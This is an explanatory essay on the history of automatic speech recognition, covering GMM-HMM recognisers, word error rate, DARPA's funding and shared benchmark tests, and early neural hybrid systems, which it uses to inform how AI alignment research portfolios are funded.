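# Choosing research portfolios when promising approaches are out of fashion: neural speech recognition and alignment funding

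## How did speech recognisers work, and how were they scored?

Automatic speech recognition uses computers to convert recorded speech into text. Researchers began trying neural networks on it in the late 1980s. A neural network is a program with many numerical weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Most of the field set neural networks aside in the 1990s for a rival statistical method, then adopted them as the standard within a few years of 2009.

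Neural networks came back into favour in speech recognition within a few years. By the late 1990s speech researchers were ignoring them, as LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), three of the method's best-known advocates, recall. In May 2009 Baker, Deng and colleagues surveyed the field in *Research Developments and Directions in Speech Recognition and Understanding, Part 1*. They found the rival method still predominant after more than 30 years and mentioned neural networks only a few times in passing. That same year two graduate students used a neural network to narrowly beat the best results on a small standard test, according to Bengio, LeCun and Hinton in *Deep Learning for AI*. In 2010 essentially the same network beat the best results on large vocabularies. By August 2012 a neural recogniser was running on Android phones, and Vanhoucke (2012), announcing it for Google in *Speech Recognition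 and Deep Learning*, called it the end of "a 20-year dry-spell".

Research funders have to decide what to do about approaches that most of a field has given up on, and funders of AI alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend) face that decision now. Whether the speech field was wrong to turn away from neural networks depends a good deal on what the rival method did well and how the field scored recognisers.

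### One word through a recogniser

*The Application of Hidden Markov Models in Speech Recognition* (Gales and Young, 2007) describes the standard speech recognition pipeline in full. The pipeline's basic framework had by then changed little for a decade or more.

Every 10 milliseconds the recogniser takes a slice of sound about 25 milliseconds long, so neighbouring slices overlap. It measures the energy in about 20 frequency bands, spaced roughly to match human hearing, and reduces the result to a short list of numbers. Engineers usually add how fast each number is changing and how fast that change is changing, which gives a feature vector of about 40 numbers. If the word "bat" lasts 0.3 seconds, it becomes 30 vectors.

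A pronunciation dictionary lists "bat" as three of the 40 or so phones in English: /b/, /ae/ and /t/. Each phone has its own hidden Markov model (HMM), which treats speech as a sequence of hidden states, each producing short slices of sound with certain probabilities. A phone normally has three states, roughly its beginning, middle and end, so "bat" has nine in a row. At each 10-millisecond step, the model either stays in its current state or moves to the next one, with a fixed probability for each. If a speaker drawls the vowel, the model spends more steps in the /ae/ states, so it can handle people talking at different speeds.

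A phone sounds different depending on the phones around it. The "oo" in "mood" and "cool" has the same dictionary symbol but sounds quite different in the two words. Recognisers therefore use a separate model for each phone in each context, such as /ae/ between /b/ and /t/. With 40 phones there are 64,000 combinations, far too many to find examples of each, so engineers pool states that resemble each other. A large system has between 1,000 and 10,000 of these pooled, or "tied", states.

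Something then has to say how well a given slice of sound fits a given state. In the dominant design this was a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), a weighted sum of bell curves:

p(x | state j) = Σₘ cⱼₘ N(x; μⱼₘ, σ²ⱼₘ)

Here x is the feature vector, N is a bell curve in 40 dimensions with centre μ and spread σ², and the weights c for each state add up to one. Each state needs several curves because men and women, or speakers with different accents, produce the same phone in distinct clusters. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) uses a large, late example as its baseline for telephone speech. That system had 9,304 tied states with 40 curves each, which is about 370,000 bell curves and 29.4 million adjustable numbers. The combination of the two models, GMM-HMM, dominated speech recognition from about 1990 to 2010.

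There are over four million ways to spread 30 slices across nine states in order. The score of each is the fit of every slice to its state multiplied by the probability of every stay or move. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best-scoring route without computing them all. It works through the slices from left to right and keeps only the best route to each state, because a worse route to the same state can never end up with a higher score. For "bat", this takes 270 small calculations. Tracing the winning route backwards shows which slices belonged to which phone.

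"Bat" and "pat" often get similar scores on sound alone. A language model settles such cases by giving the probability of each word based on the few words before it, usually one to three. Engineers get these probabilities mostly by counting. To estimate how likely "bat" is after "a baseball", they divide the number of times "a baseball bat" occurs in a large body of text by the number of times "a baseball" does, with corrections for phrases that are rare or missing.

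The full rule follows from Bayes' theorem. Write X for the sequence of feature vectors and W for a candidate sequence of words. The recogniser should return the W that is most probable given X, and since X is the same for every candidate, that is the W that maximises

p(X|W) P(W)

with the first factor from the GMM-HMM and the second from the language model. For whole sentences the search runs over all word sequences at once and drops unpromising ones as it goes. Practice was less clean than the rule. Gales and Young note that engineers multiply the logarithm of P(W) by a constant, typically between 8 and 20, that they find by trial.

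### Where a neural network fits in

The simplest useful network has one hidden layer, a bank of units between the input and the output. Each hidden unit computes

yⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(bⱼ + Σᵢ wᵢⱼ xᵢ)))

Each hidden unit multiplies every input xᵢ by a weight wᵢⱼ, adds the products and a constant bⱼ, and squashes the total into the range from 0 to 1. One unit might output a value near 1 when energy jumps in the high frequencies, as it does when a /t/ is released, and near 0 otherwise. An output layer takes weighted sums of the hidden units in the same way, with one output for each HMM state, and a last step rescales the outputs into probabilities that sum to 1. To train the network, engineers present slices whose correct state they already know, measure the error at the output, and work backwards through the layers to find which way to adjust each weight (backpropagation). The labels can come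 from the rival method, as when Hinton and colleagues ran a GMM-HMM recogniser over the recordings to get them.

Such a network can replace the GMM in scoring slices against states, leaving the dictionary, the HMM, the language model and the search unchanged. This is called a hybrid system. The network gives the probability of a state given the sound, whereas the HMM needs the probability of the sound given the state, but a simple division corrects for this. A more conservative design, the tandem system, keeps the GMM and feeds it the network's outputs as extra features. A network with more than one hidden layer is a deep neural network (DNN), and hybrid systems using DNNs prevailed after 2009.

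So the contest was over one component, and the GMM was hard to beat. With enough curves, it can match any distribution as closely as one likes. The standard fitting procedure, expectation-maximisation (EM), improves the fit to the training data with every pass until no small change would improve it further. In *Hidden Markov Models for Speech Recognition* (1991), written at AT&T Bell Laboratories as hidden Markov models took over, Juang and Rabiner listed the method's precise mathematical framework and the ease and availability of its training algorithms among the reasons for its popularity.

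EM is also easy to run on many computers at once. Each pass adds up statistics over the whole training set before changing the model, so a hundred machines can each process a hundredth of the recordings and then combine their sums. Neural networks are usually trained by changing the weights after every small batch, and each batch needs the weights left by the previous one. Even in 2012, when DNNs were gaining ground, Hinton and colleagues named the difficulty of spreading training over many machines as their biggest disadvantage.

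Adapting to a new speaker also matters a great deal in a product. Gales and Young describe two main ways to do this by moving the centres of the bell curves, which are points in the space of sounds. Maximum likelihood linear regression (MLLR) finds one stretch and shift for all the centres, so a little speech from a new user improves recognition even of phones that user has not yet uttered. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) adaptation moves each centre separately, to a weighted average of its old position and the new speaker's data, and needs more speech to help much.

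The GMM also had weaknesses, some of them visible in the design. An HMM treats each slice as independent of its neighbours once the state is known, which is false of speech. The feature vector includes rates of change to compensate. Hinton and colleagues, writing after their neural networks had beaten GMMs, add a geometrical explanation. A few numbers can describe the surface of a sphere, but covering that surface takes a great many bell curves. They believe speech is similar because a mouth and throat have only a few moving parts.

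### Word error rate

Speech researchers compare recognisers by word error rate. A scoring program lines up the recogniser's output with a human transcript in the way that needs the fewest corrections, and counts three kinds: substitutions (a wrong word), deletions (a missing word) and insertions (an extra word). Then

word error rate = 100 × (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the transcript

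In *Automatic Speech Recognition*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) work through a real telephone utterance. The speaker said "i um the phone is i left the portable phone upstairs last night", which is 13 words. The recogniser returned "i got it to the fullest i love to portable form of stores last ...". The best alignment of the two has six substitutions (such as "love" for "left" and "stores" for "upstairs"), one deletion (the first "phone") and three insertions ("got", "it" and "form"). Ten errors over 13 words give a word error rate of 76.9%.

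The word error rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors. If someone says "stop" and the recogniser outputs "it's on top", it has made one substitution and two insertions for one spoken word, an error rate of 300%.

Published improvements can be absolute or relative, and the two are easy to confuse. The error cut of "over 20%" that Google announced in 2012 was relative. Hinton and colleagues report that the word error rate on Google's voice-input task fell from 16.0% to 12.3%, which is a drop of 3.7 percentage points, or 23% of the errors. Small differences between systems may also be due to luck. Jurafsky and Martin explain the usual check, which is to split the test into short segments, calculate the difference in errors between the two systems on each, and determine whether the average difference is distinguishable from zero.

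A well-known weakness of word error rate is that it counts getting "Tuesday" wrong the same as getting "of" wrong. Researchers have not agreed on a replacement that works for every application, and a single number that anyone can compute is useful for comparing laboratories.

### The test sets

Interpreting an error rate requires knowing which recordings were used in the test. Five collections matter most for this history. US defence research money funded much of the testing, partly so that sponsors could compare the groups they supported. The smallest task of the five comes from *TIMIT Acoustic-Phonetic Continuous Speech Corpus* (Garofolo, Lamel and colleagues, 1993), and its size is taken from its distributor, the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC). The figures below for three of the others come from *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997). Lippmann prefers to judge difficulty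 by perplexity rather than vocabulary size. Perplexity is roughly the number of words the recogniser still has to choose among at each point after the language model has narrowed the options.

| Test set | Material | Size | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT | Sentences rich in varied sounds, read aloud | 630 speakers, 6,300 utterances | Researchers usually score phones, not words |
| Resource Management | Queries to a naval database, read aloud | 109 speakers, 4 hours | 1,000 words; perplexity 60, or 1,000 with no grammar |
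| Wall Street Journal, later North American Business News | Sentences from the business press, read aloud | 84 to 284 speakers, 12 to 62 hours | 5,000 words to unlimited; perplexity 45 to 160 |
| Broadcast News | Real news programmes, street interviews included | 50 or 430 hours of training speech in the experiments of Hinton and colleagues | Large vocabulary, some passages very hard |
| Switchboard | Telephone conversations between strangers | 70 to 543 speakers, up to 240 hours | 2,000 words to unlimited; perplexity 80 to 150 |

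Business news and Switchboard have ranges because their collections grew over the years. Switchboard is much harder than business news, even though their perplexities overlap, because people in conversation abandon sentences partway through and a telephone line carries less of the sound. According to Jurafsky and Martin, good systems around 2023 got about 1.4% of words wrong on clean audiobooks and 5.8% on Switchboard.

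Lippmann warns that recognisers developed for one collection of speech generally do worse on others, because so much of their performance comes from careful tuning. Hinton and colleagues similarly report that gains on TIMIT have often failed to carry over to large vocabularies. TIMIT is still useful because it is small enough for a group with little computing power to try many variations.

Lippmann mainly wanted to compare machines with people. In 1997, the machines' error rate on clearly read speech was often more than ten times the human rate. Listeners could also identify nonsense syllables, with no grammar or meaning to help them, with an error rate of about 1.5%. He concluded that researchers should look for progress partly in the low-level modelling of sounds, which the recognisers of the day did with GMMs.

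### Portfolios and fashion

A research portfolio is the set of approaches a funder supports and the share of money each receives. If a funder has ten speech groups, with nine refining GMM-HMMs and one building hybrids, its portfolio is split 90 to 10, even if nobody chose that split. The GMM-HMM is the incumbent in this example, the approach that most of a field uses and has tuned for years.

An approach is out of fashion when it has little money, staff or standing in its field, whatever its merits. Many approaches are out of fashion because they do not work, and insiders cannot easily spot the exceptions. The working group behind the 2009 survey by Baker and colleagues was asked to find directions that the field had not "adequately pursued or funded". It proposed six research programmes, on topics such as everyday noise, new languages and unfamiliar words, and none was a return to neural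 networks. The programmes were goals more than methods, so the omission is weaker evidence than it might be, but the group's seven members included Nelson Morgan, who had helped to invent the hybrid system.

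## Why did funders tie speech research money to shared tests?

Speech researchers began ranking recognisers by a single error rate on shared recordings in the mid-1980s, when their main American funder started to insist on it. The funder had paid for a large speech programme in the 1970s, quarrelled over whether the results were any good, and then largely stopped funding speech research for eight years or more. The field had critics even before that programme, and the best known was an engineer named John Pierce.

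### Pierce's attack

Pierce was a senior research manager at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. In 1966 he chaired the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which reviewed machine translation and advised the US government to spend "hardheadedly" on realistic and fairly short-range goals. Three years later, writing alone, he addressed speech recognition in a much ruder letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, titled "Whither Speech Recognition?".

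Pierce argued on scientific grounds that people do not hear every word, but guess much of what others say from what they already know. Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, a retrospective that borrows Pierce's title, summarises the point with a conversation on a noisy train, which a native speaker of English can follow and a fluent foreigner cannot. Pierce concluded that a machine able to transcribe anyone's speech would need something like a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language.

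Pierce also thought funders paid for speech recognition because it was glamorous, and he compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. In his view, the typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and nobody learned anything definite from it. He called such work "an experience, not an experiment". One could reject Pierce's pessimism about machines and still accept this criticism, since computer science in 1969 had no settled idea of what a good experiment was.

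Bell Laboratories stopped its speech recognition research. According to Furui, the work resumed some years later, when a researcher named Itakura came from the Japanese telephone company NTT. The letter did not stop government funding. In 1971 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's funder of long-range research, began a large programme called Speech Understanding Research. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), it did so against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee chaired by Pierce.

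### A programme that hit its targets and lost its funding

Lawrence Roberts, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted a machine that could recognise 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers proposed 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to extend the funding for another five.

The advisers also set numerical targets for the machine, which had to misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences while using about 300 million computer instructions per second of speech. In September 1976 a group at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) demonstrated Harpy, a system with a vocabulary of 1,011 words. It got 3% of words wrong, misunderstood 5% of sentences and ran about ten times faster than the target. In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, the group's leader, Raj Reddy, called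 this a rare case of a five-year prediction in AI coming true "on time and within budget".

Reddy was judging his own group's work, but he was open about its limits. Harpy accepted only requests that fitted a fixed grammar for document retrieval, and it compared sounds with templates made for each speaker. On strings of digits, it got 2% of words wrong with those templates and 7% with templates meant for all speakers. A telephone line could raise that to 11%.

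Accounts differ on how the programme ended. Mark Liberman, a linguist at the Linguistic Data Consortium whose talks cover this history, dates a gap in US funding for speech recognition from 1975 to 1986 and blames Pierce's criticisms. The National Research Council says the programme ran its full five years and attributes what followed to problems with testing. DARPA and its contractors had not agreed at the start how to test the finished systems. They later disagreed over how the tests had gone, and one of the main systems was never tested. Some DARPA managers decided the programme had failed, and the agency refused to fund the second five years. J. C. R. Licklider, one of the original advisers, later said that the project had met its main objectives but lacked a "conspicuously good demonstrable device".

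Harpy was demonstrated in September 1976, which suggests that the funding gap began later than 1975. The programme did end early in the sense that Roberts had planned for ten years of work and the researchers got five. The National Research Council dates DARPA's return to large-scale funding to 1984, while Liberman dates it to 1986, so the gap lasted somewhere between eight and eleven years. The gap was mainly in DARPA's funding, since an Army laboratory was still developing a word recogniser after the programme closed.

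Pierce probably deserves less of the blame than Liberman gives him. His 1969 letter did not stop DARPA from starting the programme in 1971, so it is a weak explanation for the refusal to renew the programme five years later. The timing of the quarrel over testing fits better, and the National Research Council names that quarrel as the reason DARPA and its researchers agreed on test methods so carefully when funding resumed.

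### IBM keeps an unpopular method going

During the funding gap, IBM did much of the work on the statistical approach that came to dominate the field, and paid for it as a company project. Frederick Jelinek (2009) recalls in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* that IBM feared computers would soon become so powerful that customers would stop needing better ones. Speech recognition seemed likely to use a lot of computing, so in 1971 a company task force recommended setting up a group. The group began work in early 1972, and only four of its members knew anything about speech. Jelinek, an information theorist at Cornell University, came that year for a summer job and was running the group before the summer ended.

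Jelinek and his colleague Lalit Bahl had both written doctoral theses in information theory, and they treated speech as a message sent over a noisy line. Given a sound X, they looked for the most probable words W by maximising p(X|W) P(W). They first tried this on an artificial grammar that produced unnatural sentences such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol". The designers knew the exact probability of every sentence, so they could measure how hard the task was. They devised a measure called perplexity, on which this grammar scored about 7.

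Around 1978 the group moved on to real sentences from IBM's internal correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. It promised management a recogniser that would run in essentially real time by 1984, and delivered one. Speakers had to pause between words, and the group trained the system separately for each person. A linguist on loan to the group had offered to write "a little grammar" but never did, so the group estimated the probability of each word from counts of three-word sequences. The group also pioneered modelling sound with Gaussian mixtures, building separate models for each phone in context, and pooling similar contexts. All three methods became standard in GMM-HMM recognisers.

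Many experts thought this was the wrong way to handle language. Decades later, Reddy and two colleagues recalled in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* that linguists knew no natural language could fit so simple a model. AI specialists doubted that it could represent grammar or meaning. In 1988 the IBM group submitted a paper applying the same methods to translation, and an anonymous reviewer rejected it, remarking that "the crude force of computers is not science".

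DARPA's programme had also paid for one hidden Markov system, Dragon, which James Baker, a graduate student at CMU, demonstrated in 1974. By Reddy's figures, Dragon got 51% of sentences wrong across a range of tasks, against 69% for the group's earlier system, but it was five to ten times slower. Harpy kept Dragon's idea of putting all the knowledge into one network but dropped the probabilities of moving between states. Jelinek calls Dragon clearly the best of the DARPA recognisers, which is difficult to reconcile with Harpy's scores. He was not neutral, because he had hired Baker and Dragon's other developer, Janet Baker, for IBM.

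At IBM, the Bakers built a program with a 1,000-word vocabulary that took about an hour to decode one sentence. That would have discouraged most sponsors, but IBM sold computers and had been attracted to speech partly because the work needed a lot of computing. Other companies were less patient. The Bakers left for an Exxon subsidiary in 1979 because they wanted to get simpler products to market sooner, and Exxon gave up on speech recognition less than three years later.

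The National Research Council argues that because nobody could have predicted the success of the statistical methods, funders should support competing approaches, including some from outside the mainstream. The IBM case shows that a second funder with different motives can sustain a good method. But the council was generalizing from a success, and histories of speech recognition contain much less about unpopular methods that a company funded for 12 years and that failed.

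### How Wayne's tests worked

Charles Wayne managed the DARPA programme that brought regular testing to the field. Liberman credits him with the restart and thinks no other kind of speech programme could have won American funding at the time. Wayne's scheme is an early example of the common task method, which organises research around shared data, a fixed metric and a neutral examiner.

The laboratories all worked from the same recordings, at first the naval queries of the Resource Management collection. In May 1988 several of the researchers agreed on a standard training set of 72 speakers for systems meant to work with any voice, leaving out everyone whose voice was in the coming test. *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* (Pallett, 1988) describes how the National Bureau of Standards, which soon became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ran these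 early tests. Before each meeting the Bureau sent the laboratories test sentences, mostly ones it had not used in earlier tests, and held others back for future years. The laboratories ran their own recognisers on the sentences they received and reported the results.

Agreeing on how to score the systems took a surprising amount of work. CMU's recogniser could return "CITRUS-1" for one pronunciation of "citrus", and the contractor Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN) wrote "San Diego" as two words where the official transcript had one. BBN, CMU and Texas Instruments each had their own scoring program. The Bureau wrote a common one and adopted a fixed spelling for each of 991 words.

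Even the common program understated the errors of a bad recogniser. It looked for the alignment with the fewest corrections, and some of a bad recogniser's wrong words will line up with the transcript by chance. Pallett reports a simulation of a very poor system whose true rates were 100% for insertions and 26.9% for deletions. The scoring method measured these rates as 73.2% and 0.16%. The bias almost disappeared for a system as good as the best of 1987.

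The first rounds were makeshift in other ways. For the March 1987 round, the Bureau mostly used the first 25 sentences each speaker had recorded, though people tend to read more carefully at the start of a session. That year it also had visitors speak to the systems live, to check that they worked beyond the prepared recordings. The systems took up to about 30 seconds to answer. Error rates for new speakers were comparable to those on the recordings, but the live tests took so much effort to organise that the June 1988 round omitted them.

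Groups also had to explain their work to their competitors. *Session 2* (Pallett, 1991) describes a February 1991 workshop where groups presented 14 papers on their systems and results, three of them from sites outside the DARPA programme. By then NIST was scoring all the output itself, labelling late entries and testing whether differences between systems could be due to chance. CMU had the lowest error rate among systems built to recognise any speaker, but its lead over two BBN systems was not statistically significant.

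### The case for shared tests

Liberman first argues that this arrangement protected funders from the "glamour and deceit" Pierce had complained of, because a laboratory could not pick an easy test or mark its own work. DARPA's managers could also plot error rates over time and show the decline to the people who controlled budgets.

Researchers disliked the tests at first, and Liberman says they compared them to being back in first grade. Then they found that they could check any change to a recogniser straight away, because they had the data and scoring program on their own computers. People who had objected to two tests a year began testing their own systems every hour. They could try many small changes and keep the ones that lowered the error rate.

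The meetings also attracted groups that DARPA did not fund. In Wayne (1991), *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs*, the programme manager lists ten funded groups working on spoken language and says that AT&T's voluntary participation had "greatly enriched" the work. AT&T's laboratories had abandoned speech recognition after Pierce's letter. Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI joined later. Good techniques spread quickly among these groups, though the National Research Council adds that the tests may have narrowed the range of approaches people tried.

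Sharing data on this scale required a permanent organization. Jelinek says he told DARPA in 1987 that a large American collection of text was needed, and advised against keeping it at IBM because owners of text would charge a rich company too much. The Linguistic Data Consortium opened in 1992. In *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (2022), Cieri, Liberman and colleagues on its staff write that its purpose was to remove limited access to shareable data as an obstacle to research.

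Much of the praise for shared tests comes from people who helped run them or whose institutions grew out of them, including Liberman. They have good evidence that unfunded groups chose to take part. It is harder to tell how much the tests lowered error rates, because no comparable group worked without them, and computers were becoming more powerful and collections of speech larger at the same time. Reddy and his co-authors name the statistical framework, computing power and large amounts of training data as the most important drivers of progress.

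Error rates did fall a long way. In October 1987 the best error rates on Resource Management were around 6.5%, with a grammar that limited which words could follow which. Without the grammar, the worst were around 155%, mostly from wrong and extra words. By February 1991 the best system trained on its own speaker had reached 1.8%, and the systems built for any speaker ranged from 3.6% to 9.7%. The comparison slightly exaggerates the improvement. The 1987 test for systems trained on their own speakers had 200 sentences, and the Bureau had picked 40 of them because BBN's recogniser had done badly on them before.

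Sentences read aloud were also much easier to recognize than natural speech. At the 1991 workshop, researchers discussed results on spontaneous questions about air travel. One speaker had said "uh" 24 times in 12 sentences, and about half of that speaker's words were misrecognized. One participant put the current word error rate at close to 15%, leaving out the two worst speakers.

DARPA kept replacing tasks with harder ones, so the best published error rate could rise while recognisers were improving. On real news broadcasts, the lowest error rate was 16.2% in 1997. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports a rate of 13.5% a year later, a cut of about a sixth. Despite this improvement, DARPA's spending on speech research declined in the late 1990s, according to *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research* in the trade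 magazine Speech Technology.

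## How well did neural recognisers do while they were out of favour?

In the early 1990s the main neural groups began using the same tests as their GMM-HMM rivals, so their scores can be compared. The first neural recognisers of the late 1980s could not have been scored on those tests, because they classified single sounds that somebody had already cut out of a recording.

### Networks for single sounds

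The best known of these early systems is the time-delay neural network, which Waibel, Hinton and colleagues described in *Phoneme Recognition Using Time-Delay Neural Networks* (1989). It had to decide whether a 150-millisecond stretch of sound, divided into 15 slices, contained a /b/, a /d/ or a /g/. The clues are a short burst and the shift in frequencies that follows it, leading into the next vowel. The burst may come a little earlier or later in the stretch, and an ordinary network would have to learn to spot it separately at each position.

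In the time-delay network, each unit in the first hidden layer takes input from only three neighbouring slices at a time as it slides along the whole stretch. A second layer does the same with five neighbouring outputs of the first. Because each unit keeps the same weights as it slides, and the output layer adds up the evidence for each consonant over time, a burst counts equally wherever it falls.

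On 1,946 test sounds from three Japanese speakers, the network chose the right consonant 98.5% of the time. The best HMM the group trained for comparison was right 93.7% of the time, so the network made about a quarter as many errors. But the task was very narrow, with only three possible answers, a separate network for each speaker, and recordings in which the position of each consonant was already marked. The HMMs were also cruder than the GMM-HMM, because they replaced each slice with the nearest of a fixed set of typical sounds, which loses detail that bell curves keep.

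Words run together in ordinary speech, so a recogniser has to find where each sound begins and ends while it works out what the sound is. Networks of the 1980s had no good way to do this. A network cannot simply classify whole utterances instead, because the number of possible word sequences is generally infinite (Bourlard and Morgan, *Hybrid HMM/ANN Systems for Speech Recognition*).

### Deriving the hybrid

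Hervé Bourlard and Nelson Morgan, who worked at the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley, built the hybrid system, in which the HMM handled timing. For a slice of sound x and a state q, the system's neural network gives P(q|x), but the HMM needs p(x|q).

It is not obvious that a network's outputs are probabilities at all. Suppose the training recordings contain ten slices that look exactly alike. The labels assign seven of them to /th/, the first sound of "three", and three to /dh/, the first sound of "the". During training, the target is 1 for the labelled state and 0 for every other state. The network must give identical slices identical outputs, so it cannot hit all ten targets. If its output for /th/ is g, the total squared error on that output is

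7(1 − g)² + 3g²

This is smallest when g = 0.7, which is the share of those slices that really were /th/. The general proof works the same way. For a slice x and a state q, the average squared error is

P(q|x)(1 − g)² + (1 − P(q|x))g² = (g − P(q|x))² + P(q|x)(1 − P(q|x))

The last term does not contain g, so training can only reduce the term before it, which reaches zero when g equals P(q|x).

The proof assumes that the network is large enough to represent the true probabilities and that training finds the lowest possible error. Neither assumption held exactly in practice. Renals, Morgan and colleagues (1994), in *Connectionist Probability Estimators in HMM Speech Recognition*, stopped training early so that the network would not fit the quirks of its training data, but they still report that its outputs were good estimates of the probabilities.

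Bayes' theorem turns these outputs into something the HMM can use:

P(q|x) / P(q) = p(x|q) / p(x)

P(q) is the share of training slices labelled q, which engineers can count. The right-hand side is the quantity the HMM needs, divided by p(x), the overall probability of that slice of sound. Nobody knows p(x), but it is the same for every state. Every route through the HMM covers every slice, so dividing by p(x) changes every route's score equally and doesn't affect which route is best.

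Robinson, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Connectionist Speech Recognition of Broadcast News*, plot a network's outputs over the phrase "one two three". The main confusion is between /dh/ and /th/ at the start of "three". One slice from such a place might look like this, with invented numbers:

| | /dh/ | /th/ |
|---|---|---|
| Network output | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Share of training slices | 0.020 | 0.005 |
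| Output divided by share | 25 | 60 |

The raw output favours /dh/, but after the division /th/ scores 2.4 times as high. If p(x) were 0.001, the two likelihoods would be 0.025 and 0.060, and the ratio would still be 2.4. The output for /dh/ is high partly because /dh/ is common, occurring in words like "the" and "this". The language model already accounts for how common those words are, which it learns from far more text than there is transcribed speech, so without the division the recogniser would count their frequency twice.

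The hybrid also relaxed two of the GMM-HMM's assumptions. A network can take in several neighbouring slices at once, so it can learn how they depend on each other. EM training fits each state's bell curves to that state's own sounds, whereas a network learns what separates one sound from another. A recogniser has to choose between sounds, so this uses the adjustable numbers more efficiently.

### Resource Management

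Renals and colleagues tested the hybrid on the naval queries of Resource Management. They started with Decipher, a GMM-HMM recogniser from the research institute SRI International, and replaced its state scores with scores from a neural network. The network took nine slices at a time, each described by 26 numbers. It had 1,000 hidden units, 69 outputs (one for each phone) and over 300,000 weights. Training took one or two days on a purpose-built machine with 16 processors, which did the arithmetic about a hundred times faster than the group's workstations.

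The fairest comparison is with a version of Decipher that also had one model per phone and ignored the neighbouring phones. On the February 1991 test, this GMM-HMM got 11.0% of words wrong and the hybrid got 5.8% wrong. The full Decipher system had supplied the hybrid's training labels, which gave it a slight advantage. With labels from the simpler version, the hybrid's error rate was 6.1%. A network half the size, with about as many parameters as the simple GMM-HMM, got about 8.0% wrong.

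But the hybrid had to compete with the full Decipher system rather than the simple version. The full system had over 3,000 models of phones in context, and its error rate was 3.8%. To catch up, the hybrid needed to model context too, but it could not copy the HMM method directly, because a network with a separate output for every phone in every context would have been enormous.

Giving the network finer outputs could also make it less accurate. A joint team from SRI, ICSI and Stanford first tried 200 outputs, one for each HMM state, in place of 69, and the error rate rose by almost 30%. In *Combining Neural Networks and Hidden Markov Models for Continuous Speech Recognition*, Cohen, Rumelhart and colleagues say they think the error rose because training forced the network to separate nearly identical slices. The end of one state of a vowel sounds much like the start of the next. A GMM avoids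 this problem because EM training fits each state to its own slices without pushing it away from the others.

To solve this, the group gave the network several output layers on top of one shared hidden layer. Each output layer covered 69 phones in one kind of context, such as after a sound made with the lips. For each slice of speech, the group trained only the relevant output layer, so the network learned to tell phones apart within a context but never to distinguish the same phone in different contexts. Every layer started from the simple network's weights, which helped where examples were scarce. The new network had 17 times as many outputs as the simple one but fewer than five times as many weights.

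The table gives the error rates on three test sets, first with the task's grammar, then without one.

| System | Adjustable numbers | February 1991 | September 1992, first set | September 1992, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple hybrid | 0.3 million | 5.8%, 24.7% | 10.9%, 31.5% | 9.5%, 30.9% |
| Hybrid with context | 1.4 million | 4.7%, 18.4% | 7.6%, 27.1% | 6.6%, 24.9% |
| Full GMM-HMM | 5.5 million | 3.8%, 19.3% | 10.1%, 29.2% | 7.0%, 26.6% |
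| Simple hybrid and full GMM-HMM combined | 6.1 million | 3.2%, 15.9% | 7.7%, 25.4% | 5.7%, 21.5% |

The hybrid with context beat the full GMM-HMM in five of the six comparisons, with a quarter as many parameters. In four of those five, it made only 5% to 7% fewer errors, and each test set had just 300 sentences from 10 to 12 speakers, so some of those wins may be luck. The tests also left out a stronger version of SRI's Decipher, which had separate models for men and women. A cautious reading is that the two methods performed about equally well on this task.

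The combined system, which scored each state with a weighted sum of the logarithms of the two systems' scores, is more impressive. It made between 13% and 24% fewer errors than the full GMM-HMM in all six comparisons, so even the simple network must have been picking up something in the sound that the GMM-HMM missed with its 5.5 million well-tuned parameters. On the February 1991 test, the combined system's error rate of 3.2% also beat the 3.6% scored by the best speaker-independent recogniser of the time, although the combined system came later.

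The hybrids saved memory, but Cohen and colleagues note that their networks needed much more arithmetic than the equivalent Gaussian mixtures, both in training and in use. A group without special hardware would have found it hard to repeat their experiments.

### ABBOT in the ARPA tests

Tony Robinson and his colleagues at Cambridge University built a hybrid called ABBOT around a recurrent network, in which the hidden layer's values at one time step become extra inputs at the next. The network can therefore carry information forward from the beginning of an utterance, whereas the ICSI networks had a fixed window of nine slices. ABBOT also delayed its output by four slices so that it could use a little of the speech that came next.

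Engineers train a recurrent network by treating each time step as a separate layer and running backpropagation through all of them. Renals and colleagues pointed out that a recurrent network is in this sense a deep network, with as many layers as time steps. ABBOT's networks were also very small, each with 256 feedback values and about 80,000 adjustable parameters by the late 1990s.

ABBOT entered the annual tests run for DARPA (called ARPA for part of the 1990s). In November 1993, Cambridge and ICSI both did the smaller of the two main tests, with *Wall Street Journal* sentences and a 5,000-word vocabulary. In the baseline condition, all entrants had to use the same language model and one of two training sets of about 7,200 sentences. This makes the comparison unusually clean, because the scores mostly reflect how well each group modelled sound.

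ABBOT got 13.5% of words wrong. *1993 Benchmark Tests for the ARPA Spoken Language Program*, the official report by Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, gives the lowest error rate as 8.7%. The group developing the HMM Toolkit, in the same Cambridge department as ABBOT's, achieved this with a GMM-HMM. ABBOT made about 55% more errors than that system, and Boston University (10.3%) and Philips (12.3%) also did better than ABBOT. The highest error rate was 17.7%, about twice the lowest, and seems to have been that of ICSI's hybrid. The test had only 200 sentences from 10 speakers, but gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

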